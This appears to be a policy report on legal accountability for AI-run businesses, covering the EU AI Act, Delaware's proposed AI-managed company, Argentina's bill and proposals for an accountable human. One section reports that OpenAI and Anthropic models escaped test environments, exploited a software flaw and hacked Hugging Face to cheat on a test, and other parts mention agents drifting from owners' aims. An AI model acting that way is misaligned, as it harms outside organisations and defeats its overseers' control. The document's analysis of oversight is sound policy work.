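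Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The courier could therefore learn that a low reliability score had cost him his work. He would have no right under this article to get the work back, receive compensation or learn the overseer's name.

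The article is also an awkward fit for AI-run businesses. It describes a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output", which implies that someone at the company reads the output and then decides. In the shop, the agent's output is the decision. A court would probably treat that output as the company's own decision, just as a company with no human managers probably still counts as a deployer. The right will probably have no practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk do not apply until then.

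Two less prominent provisions may be more useful. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. An overseer employed by the shop would have some protection against dismissal if they told the authorities that nobody had given them real power over the agent, but not if they had only annoyed the director by stopping the agent too often. Article 110 adds the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits. Such an organisation could sue on behalf of customers whom the shop's credit agent had treated unlawfully, but couriers are not consumers and would have to seek redress another way.

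### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A courier who wants compensation must generally rely on national law, apart from claims under the GDPR and the new product liability rules. He will usually have to prove that the shop was at fault, that he suffered a loss, and that the fault caused the loss. Causation may be the hardest to prove when an AI agent made the decision, because even a shop that had no overseer could argue that an overseer would have approved it anyway.

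The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with this problem. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. For a deployer, the relevant faults included failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions. The directive would have given businesses a financial reason to take oversight seriously even if no inspector visited them.

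In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were already enough, but neither would compensate a courier simply for losing his work. Uuk reports that the German MEP Axel Voss accuses the Commission of neglecting AI liability since its current term began, and that other MEPs have proposed adding liability rules to fill gaps in the Act.

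### When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other companies

The first serious test of the Commission's powers involved AI labs rather than their customers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan's July article describes how they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

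On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, though Article 92, on evaluations, does not mention timing.

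The Commission started by sending questions about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The evaluation unit has 36 people, or roughly one for each company. In October, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, explains that the office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

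By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, they matter for any law that relies on human oversight, because an overseer cannot supervise an agent that even its developer struggles to monitor.

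*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act may not cover the hacks, because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its scope. On a plain reading, the case against coverage is strong, because the Act regulates products and a company that is still testing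 a model has not yet offered it to anyone.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text gives this view some support. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so it may already have been on sale. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world, although the drafters were probably thinking of planned field trials, not escapes.

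Whoever is right in this dispute, a law that applies only from the point of sale has a real weakness. An agent can harm outsiders before anyone sells it, so the law may come too late. Criminal law and ordinary liability still apply to the hacks, but they are not much clearer. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without a human telling it to.

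Opinions on the Commission's performance differ. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act powerful enough, because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines or bans. Voss told Politico that enforcement was not at the level he would like. In an open letter, several organisations and researchers, including the AI scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to use every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, because the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations.

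Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still reading replies. That is not unusually slow for a legal investigation of a large company, and a rushed case could fail in court. But these incidents were conspicuous, and two of the best-known AI companies had disclosed them themselves. If an AI-run shop quietly stopped using its overseer, the shop would not disclose it and the press would not report it, so a national authority with less expertise than the Commission would have to find out on its own.

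### Did the postponement help?

The case for postponing the high-risk duties rests mainly on the missing standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes standards as a major difficulty that contributed to the delay. Without them, a provider would have had to build its system around a guess at what "effectively" overseeing an agent meant, at the risk that some of the 27 national authorities would disagree. The authorities were not ready either. If the duties had started in August 2026 as planned, companies in several countries would have had no designated authority to ask about them.

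Critics of the delay disagree about what is wrong. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive, that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the delay only gives Brussels more time. Supporters of strict rules have the opposite worry. The New York Times investigation found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that a law once hailed as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale. If companies expect another postponement, they have little reason to prepare for this deadline.

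The argument about standards is convincing for providers, who have to design systems for oversight, but weaker for deployers. A shop does not need a European standard to choose a competent person, train them and give them authority to stop an agent, although that person can do much more with a system designed for oversight. The EU could have introduced the duty to name an overseer before the technical requirements. This would at least have produced some evidence about whom companies appoint.

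Because systems already on the market are exempt, the sixteen-month delay will also leave many systems launched in that time exempt even after it ends, including agents that companies are buying now, while AI-run businesses are still new. Whether the extra time was worth this depends on whether the EU finishes the standards and member states appoint and staff their authorities before December 2027.

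## Company-law proposals for businesses run by AI

The AI Act regulates AI systems and assumes that a person runs the company using them, but company law determines whether a person must. If every company must have a human director, even the example shop with no human involved day to day has a person an official can write to. Otherwise, the Act may have to treat a company with no active human as a deployer.

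Delaware and Argentina are considering allowing AI agents to manage companies, while legislators in Ohio and Missouri have proposed barring AI from management.

### Who can be a company director in the EU

An AI agent cannot be a director anywhere in the EU, because directors must be natural persons or, in some countries, companies. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Poland and Sweden accept only natural persons. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands also accept companies as directors, as does Spain for unlisted companies. In France, the manager of an ordinary limited company (SARL) must be a natural person, but the president of a simplified joint-stock company (SAS) can be another company.

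Both approaches are meant to hold a human liable in the end. Belgium and Spain require a company that serves as a director to name a human representative, who is liable as if they were the director. Dutch law makes the people who run such a company jointly liable with it.

Unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, these rules already require the Stockholm café's operating company to have people on its board, and anyone can look up their names in a public register. This applies whether the company sells coffee or scores credit, so it would cover all eight of the example shop's activities.

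But a director may have little to do with running the business. Company law does not require a director to read an agent's logs or know how to stop it. A director who ignored the business completely would probably breach the duty of care, but directors generally owe that duty to the company. If the shop's director also owned it, probably nobody would bring a claim unless the shop went bankrupt. A courier whom the agent had dropped could not normally sue for breach of the duty.

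Founders can also choose between national rules to some extent, because a company registered in one member state can trade in the others. The European Commission's proposed EU-wide company form, EU Inc., would give them another option. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised in January 2026 that founders would be able to register online within 48 hours. The rules on directors will matter more for AI-run businesses than the speed of registration. If an EU Inc. could have another company as its only director without having to name a human, founders could use the form to avoid the German or Swedish rule.

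### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must be natural persons. The rules for American limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes a 2016 argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that an autonomous system could in theory set up an LLC, because the formation rules do not explicitly require a human.

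Delaware wants to test a company form designed for AI managers. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) announced a joint resolution towards a supervised trial, or "sandbox", which still needed legislation. A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission and a group formed by the Secretary of State then worked on the idea, according to the *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). This work led to a draft bill in the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026.

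The bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. An AI agent would manage it. Its one owner, called the member, would choose the agent and supply the capital. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. A court could dissolve an AIC that went 30 days without an AI agent, so humans could manage one only temporarily.

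During the trial, a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's chief justice, would decide which AICs to admit. Each test could last up to 24 months. The committee could exempt participants from particular state laws if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The Secretary of State could suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe, for example, that it was breaking the law or acting outside its approved purpose.

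The example shop probably could not take part in the trial. The bill would let AICs test their agents only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, this would rule out selling to consumers or hiring self-employed couriers. This limit would make the trial safer, but Delaware would learn little about how AI managers treat the people least able to protect themselves.

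### The humans behind an AIC

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity". That matches the bill's general definition, but the trial admits only entities organised under Delaware law as members. The owner of every AIC in the trial would therefore be another company.

Two humans would still have to be identifiable. The application must name an individual as the point of contact. The AIC's registered agent, a local firm that receives legal documents for it, must also have the contact details of a "member representative", who must be an individual too. Neither would have to supervise the AI agent, but the representative would accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts by taking the job.

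Under the Delaware House of Representatives draft, the member could see any company record and could alter the agent or dissolve the company at any time. Before the trial, the member would have to swear that it was technically able to shut the agent down. The AI manager would have to document every action. PocketOS's founder would have wanted such a log, but it would not have prevented the loss of the database.

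An AIC could not outlive its owner either. If its member died, went bankrupt or was dissolved, the AIC would lose its member and be dissolved automatically. This would deal with a shop that keeps trading after its owner has vanished, but only if somebody notices and can reach the agent's accounts.

### Does a legal identity help people who sue?

Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI compliance software, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents will trade regardless of the law, and that without a legal home in the United States they will do so offshore or on anonymous infrastructure. In their view, giving an agent a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

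This argument is weaker than it sounds, because claimants can already sue an ordinary company. If the example shop's agent breaks a contract, the supplier can sue the shop. An AIC would improve only on a company with no money, or on an agent trading without a company.

The less publicised parts of the bill are more useful to claimants. An AIC would have to hold capital, whereas many new companies can start with almost none. The law would also presume that the company knew whatever its agent knew or could work out, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, so a supplier who accused an AIC of fraud would not have to prove what happened inside a language model. The EU has no rule this direct, and its withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have created only a limited presumption of causation.

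In return, the member would be protected from the AIC's debts. It would lose that protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, which the bill defines to include conduct the member should have known was illegal. The member would also be liable if it allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

This last exception comes closest of these proposals to dealing with gradual drift. If a shop set up to sell running shoes slowly turned into a lender, an inattentive owner could be liable for the loans. But the exception would not apply if the shop kept selling shoes and treated its couriers worse each month, because its purpose would not have changed.

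TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the liability shield too generous and poorly justified. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, another law professor, instead questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection at all.

The bill's text gives at least one reason to share Lipton's doubt. A member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means, among other things, that its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the state. Creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and a court orders an AIC with assets of $300,000 and debts of $100,000 to pay $1 million in damages. Its liabilities are now $1.1 million, so it needs assets of more than $1.2 million, and the member must add over $900,000.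 Read this way, the duty would make the member pay nearly all of the damages.

But another clause protects the member from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to decide which clause prevails. The stricter reading, which makes the member cover the losses, would better suit an accountable-human mandate because it gives the member a strong reason to watch the agent. It would also remove much of the appeal of forming an AIC.

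### The backlash in Congress

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that he wants details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

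The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run it and the founder whose firm is helping to build it. Delaware also has money at stake, since corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees that AICs could generate.

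In its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also complains of a lack of transparency. The bill would exempt records that participants give the regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. The sandbox committee would have to publish a final report after the last test, but interim reports would be optional. According to Spotlight Delaware, supporters want the trial to learn how autonomous businesses operate. Under these disclosure rules, outsiders would learn much less about this than the regulators, and much later.

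The bill's sponsors had not yet introduced it when Quinn wrote about it on 19 November. They expect to do so in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a more radical bill in May 2026, as part of replacing the company law in force since 1972. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises the case that Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, made in the Financial Times on 4 June. AI agents or robots would operate a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but would not need any. It would have to disclose its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

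Milei considers limited liability a precondition for such companies, because nobody will risk everything on a system that uses its own judgement in unpredictable conditions. He compares it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cites Sarcuni v. bZx DAO, a 2023 American case in which a court found that a blockchain-based organisation could be a general partnership, whose members have no limited liability.

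The bill requires more humans than this pitch suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) draws on legal analyses of its most autonomous format, a company recorded on a blockchain. Even this would need:

- a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature;
- a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation;
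- a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

A director who configures or supervises an AI system would also remain answerable for what it does. This resembles an accountable-human rule, but it could easily discourage supervision, because a director whose liability depends on supervising the system can reduce that liability by supervising less. The safer design would make a named person liable because of their position, whether or not they supervised the system.

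The promoter's liability has a different weakness, because most of the harm an AI-run company could do would come long after its formation. It is also unclear whom a corporation without shareholders should disclose as its ultimate owner. The natural candidate would be the person who controls the agent, but the agent's designers may have set it up so that nobody controls it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. He argued that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. He also warned that legal status would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems alike. He pointed out that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

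Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, because officials would have a named structure to deal with. Delaware's argument is the same and has the same limits. A named company helps a creditor collect a debt if the company has money. It does much less to address Harari's second worry, that companies with no human owners could accumulate property and influence while obeying the law and paying their bills. Under Delaware's plan, the profits at least belong to a member that can close the company.

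In early July 2026, Argentina's Congress had yet to decide on the bill.

### Ohio and Missouri: no AI managers

Some American legislators want to ban AI managers. In September 2025, Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced HB 469. *Ohio Bill Aims to Prohibit AI Programs from Legal Personhood* (Manning, 2025) reports that the bill would deny AI systems legal personhood, stop them from owning property and bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers. Humans would be liable when an AI system broke the law.

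The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a committee text that combines House Bills 1746 and 1769, contains a similar ban and would void any appointment of an AI to such a role. Money or property that an AI system managed would belong to the people or organisations responsible for the system, and nobody could escape liability by blaming the AI alone.

A ban on AI directors would change little for the example shop with one human director. The director could keep the title, let the agents make every decision and sign whatever they produced. The ban would have more effect on a company with no humans, which would have to appoint a human director, but the ban would not require that person to do anything in the role.

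Missouri's proposal would require deployers and developers to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, this duty does not depend on a list of uses. An agent that signs supplier contracts affects property, so the duty would probably cover most of what an AI-run shop does.

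The duty would be fairly easy to meet on paper, however. Deployers could show proper oversight by following Missouri's standards for AI risk management or, if there were none, the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. That framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind and does not specify how much a shop's overseer must check. A deployer that followed the standards could still owe ordinary damages for negligence but would not face punitive damages or criminal liability.

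The Missouri text also would not automatically make owners pay. It puts responsibility for harm on the deployer or user, and a deployer can be a corporation. An owner who personally controlled the agents might also count as a deployer, because the definition includes anyone who "exercises authority over an AI system", but a passive owner of an empty shell company probably would not.

One sentence in the text also needs correcting. It allows developers to be held liable for harm caused by defects, but ends by providing that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer". The drafters presumably meant "the deployer".

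### The A-corp: owned by humans, run by AI

A ban on AI managers assumes that humans can take responsibility for everything AI agents do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this will often be impossible, partly because nobody will know which agent did what.

They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI visits because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

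Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity links each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can punish or reward the right one. A rule requiring an accountable human needs only thin identity.

They argue that this is not enough. If a shop worker murders people, there may be reason to hold the employer liable for hiring or supervising the worker badly, but the law also needs to deter the worker, who knows about the plan and can easily abandon it. Similarly, an owner may take every reasonable precaution and still be unable to predict what an AI agent will do. The law should then have some way to influence the agent directly, whether or not the agent is conscious.

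One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would have identifiable human owners but AI managers, and could own property, make contracts and go to court. Each of its official actions would carry a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a senior AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions to other agents. If a shop were an A-corp, its manager might let a buying agent spend €500 a day but not sign a lease. A supplier could check the certificate before accepting an order and trace it to the shop's owner. The owner might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

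The certificate solves thin identity quite well for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one. It also gives some protection against forged instructions like those used successfully against the Wall Street Journal's vending machine. But it does not stop an agent from doing harm that requires no certificate, such as breaking into a network or insulting a courier. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and discuss making A-corps mandatory where the law has leverage, such as over access to American markets or computing power.

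The proposal relies on self-interest to establish thick identity. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its managers would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals, and would avoid breaking the law because paying damages would use up the company's resources. A-corps that organised themselves badly would run out of money and disappear.

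This depends on agents managing their resources much better than those in the published trials did. Claudius gave away its stock when journalists asked, and Mona spent nearly all of the Stockholm café's money. Future agents will probably do better, but a fine would then work only if it exceeded the agent's gain and somebody discovered the offence. A capable agent that treats damages as a cost of doing business might also decide that some offences are worth committing. Badly run A-corps that go bankrupt would also leave creditors unpaid.

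The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime and to register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues counter that criminals can already use anonymous agents, so a compulsory register of owners would make crime harder. This is a convincing argument for registration and for giving each AI-run business a known human owner, but it would be just as strong if the company's managers had to be human.

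### A human-controlled holding company

Brensing, an independent researcher, wants to put an AI system in charge of an operating company with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability and could reverse the arrangement. The pilot he is developing with EU limited companies has not yet produced results.

His reasons differ from Delaware's. He is unsure whether AI systems could become conscious, and wants institutions that would allow cooperation with them if they did. But his proposal does not depend on AI consciousness, because companies already have legal rights though no one thinks they have feelings.

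Brensing also raises a serious objection to accountable-human rules. He argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, the law can still name a developer, operator or owner as responsible, but that responsibility becomes merely formal if the person no longer makes the decisions. The experiments on human overseers give this some support. Yet his own solution has the same difficulty. The humans in the holding company must understand the operating company well enough to know when to step in, and adding a second company does not give them more time to read the logs.

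A pilot in the EU would also have to comply with national rules on directors. In Germany, the operating company would need a human managing director, who would be legally in charge of the business the AI was supposed to run. In the Netherlands, the holding company could be the director, and its own directors would share its liability. Under either arrangement, the AI could make the everyday decisions without being a legal manager. The pilot may therefore be an ordinary group of companies whose directors delegate a great deal to the AI.

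### How the proposals compare with the AI Act

| Rule or proposal | Coverage | Named person | Information | Power to intervene | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems | A human overseer, whose name no authority receives | About the high-risk system | Over the high-risk system | Usually the company |
| EU rules requiring human directors | All limited companies registered in the country | Yes, on a public register | Available, but the director may not look | Over the whole business | The director, mainly to the company |
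| Delaware's AIC | Companies admitted to the trial | A contact and a member representative | Full records and a log of every action | The member can change or stop the agent | The company; the member in some cases |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | Companies that choose this form | A legal representative and a promoter | Depends on whether a director supervises | Depends on whether a director supervises | The promoter at formation; a supervising director |
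| Missouri's bill | AI that could affect welfare, property or safety | Human officers, but the deployer can be a company | Part of "proper oversight" | Part of "proper oversight" | The deployer or user; sometimes the developer |
| A-corp | Companies that adopt the form, or all if compulsory | A human owner | Certified actions are traceable | The owner controls the certificate at first | The company; an owner who could have prevented the harm |
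| Brensing's holding company | Companies that choose this form | The people who control the holding company | Depends on the holding company | Through the holding company | The holding company |

Ohio's ban on AI managers resembles Missouri's.

Unlike the AI Act, most of the company-law approaches apply to the whole business. A German director or the member of an AIC can overrule both the pricing agent and the courier agent. But the Act sets a higher standard for the human's competence. Article 26 requires an overseer to have training and support, whereas Delaware's member representative could be someone who has never used an AI agent.

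Critics see the Delaware bill as a way to escape responsibility, but it has the best provisions on information and power. Its weakness is that it gives both to a company. This would be largely fixed if the bill defined the member representative as a competent person who has personal access to the logs and can stop the agent. An AIC would then have a more capable human behind it than most ordinary firms do. It is harder to decide whether that person should also pay for the agent's mistakes, because few people would take the job on those terms without insurance.

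Company law is also limited because it generally follows the place where a company is registered, while the AI Act can apply wherever people use a system's output. If Germany required human directors and Argentina did not, the shop could register in Buenos Aires and keep selling to customers in Berlin. A redrafted EU duty would therefore have to depend on where a business trades as well as where it is registered.

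## Extending the duties to all AI-run commerce, and the objections

Article 26 requires an overseer for only three of the example shop's eight activities. A general rule requiring an accountable human would also have to cover its buying, pricing and contracts. Such a rule would burden many firms that have done nothing wrong, so it needs a strong justification, and the main one is safety.

### The safety argument

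Supporters seldom set the argument out in full. This is a reconstruction in steps:

| Step | Evidence for it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can run a firm for months with little human help | Andon Labs' shop and café | Agents will learn to make a profit, because firms that keep losing money close |
| The firm's aims can part from those of any person | Tests in which a single agent pursued its goal in harmful ways | The same can happen slowly across a whole firm |
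| The firm can go on trading, spending and signing contracts | Few rules require anyone to check what a solvent company's agents do | Banks, suppliers and customers will not stop it first |
| A person with knowledge and power may notice and stop it | Overseers in experiments caught roughly 40% to 75% of errors | People can spot slow changes as well as single errors, and the agents will obey them |
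| Having something to lose makes that person more careful | Surveys and interviews in banking | Bankers describe their own behaviour accurately, and shopkeepers would react as they do |

The idea that a whole firm can drift is central to the argument but has the least direct evidence. Baum and colleagues do explain how it could happen, using the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Human managers pass on such plans through training and conversation, and can ask employees whether they see why something matters. An AI agent has no professional upbringing, and talking to it may not change what it does later. The example shop's agents could therefore handle every order correctly while the business became one its owner would never have started.

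The argument does not depend on people being excellent overseers. Someone who caught one serious problem in three would be worth having if nobody else were looking. But couriers notice when they stop getting work, suppliers notice unpaid invoices, and banks notice strange payments, so an accountable person adds most where harm is spread thinly across many people or falls on those who have no dealings with the shop. The experiments on overseers did not test harm of that kind.

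Naming a person also achieves little if the agents can bypass the stop button. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This is a reason to have people watch AI-run firms, but it also casts doubt on how much those people could do.

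### What Britain's rules for bankers have achieved

British finance already has something close to a requirement for an accountable human. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. An owner who leaves everything to AI agents could claim ignorance more convincingly than those bankers could.

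Britain's answer was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, explains the rules in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Regulators must approve each senior manager as "fit and proper". Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Managers must take reasonable steps to carry out their responsibilities, so not knowing about a problem is a poor excuse if they should have asked.

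The PRA surveyed 140 firms, and about 95% said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer, but independent research found something similar. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports interviews with senior industry insiders. Several saw more careful decisions and better records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023) studied a similar Australian law for bank executives, using a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organisations. It found that the law made executives feel more accountable and encouraged more diligent behaviour.

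This evidence comes largely from what people in the industry said. It supports the claim that personal accountability changes how managers work, but it is a much weaker basis for judging whether customers suffer less harm.

The EU has comparable rules. At least two people must effectively direct a bank, and supervisors check managers' reputation, knowledge and experience. A 2024 amendment also requires banks to write down each senior manager's duties. Ireland went further in 2023 with a regime for banks, insurers and investment firms, according to PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*. EU law therefore already requires certain businesses to have competent, identifiable humans in charge, but extending that requirement to ordinary businesses, such as a shop that sells trainers, would be new.

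### A redrafted duty

The following duty is invented for illustration, like the example shop, though most of its parts borrow from existing rules:

1. **Coverage.** A business needs an accountable person if its AI agents can commit it to more than €10,000 a month, or decide who works for it, without a person approving each case.
2. **Named person.** A competent human being accepts the role and appears on a public register.
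3. **Information.** That person receives regular reports on what the agents do and can read their logs.
4. **Power to intervene.** The person can suspend any agent, freeze payments, cancel credentials and stop new contracts without anyone else's consent.
5. **Answerability.** The person is liable for failing to take reasonable steps, and the business insures itself against harm to others.
6. **Foreign businesses.** A business outside the EU that trades there also appoints a representative in the EU who can halt its sales to EU customers.

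Gardhouse and colleagues draw three lessons for regulators that shaped this draft. They warn against regulating AI models and systems as self-contained objects, because an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. They also warn that responsibility is split among companies that each have only part of the information, and that regulators rely too much on reports filed before a product goes on sale.

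### Which businesses the duty would cover

Under the redrafted duty, coverage would depend on what the agents are allowed to do, regardless of how the provider describes the software. The pricing agent and the courier agent would count equally. The rule would also be easier to apply, because an inspector could check a spending threshold against bank statements. By contrast, Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be clearly placed in the AI Act's risk categories.

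Financial law already works similarly, since a firm that takes deposits needs a banking licence whatever software it runs. The PRA found that firms from international banks to credit unions had put the Senior Managers Regime into practice, although smaller firms were less convinced that it was proportionate.

Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI instead place the heaviest duties on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this could miss capable agents from smaller companies. It would also miss the example shop, which does not develop AI.

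A spending threshold, by contrast, would catch too much. A supermarket whose forecasting software reorders milk might spend €10,000 by early morning, though it would have plenty of managers who could serve as the accountable human, so compliance would cost it little. Owners could try to stay under the threshold by splitting one shop into 20 companies, so the law would have to add up the spending of all companies under common control. It would also have to disregard approvals by people who click without looking, much as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's reviewers.

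### A name on a public register

Company registers already list directors, so adding one more name would be cheap. British financial regulators also keep a directory of people whom firms or regulators have assessed. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists this directory among the requirements that the regulator is making less burdensome, which suggests that keeping such a register accurate takes some work.

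Privacy law limits what a register can make public. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to information on companies' ultimate owners. Publishing only a name and a business address, as registers do for directors, would probably carry less legal risk.

Advance approval is harder to justify for shops than for banks. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes cutting the deadline for approving a senior manager from three months to two. AI agents can set up an online shop in an afternoon, and no authority could vet every applicant at that speed. It would be more realistic for the accountable person to confirm the appointment using a verified electronic identity, and for authorities to check competence in a sample of cases.

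Lawmakers should also avoid naming too many people, because one person with real power over a shop would be more useful than several who only hold certificates. Under the British regime, firms must certify risk-taking staff below senior manager level every year. Several firms told the UK government that the certificate had become a formality, and the government now plans to remove this requirement from the statute.

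### Reports and the power to act on them

Useful reports would compare the business with its past: how many couriers it dropped, how many complaints it received, and which sources of income are new. Suppose the shop's agents find that late fees on instalments are more profitable than selling shoes. A line showing that these fees had grown from 1% to 15% of income would alert the director, who could decide whether the shop should be in that business.

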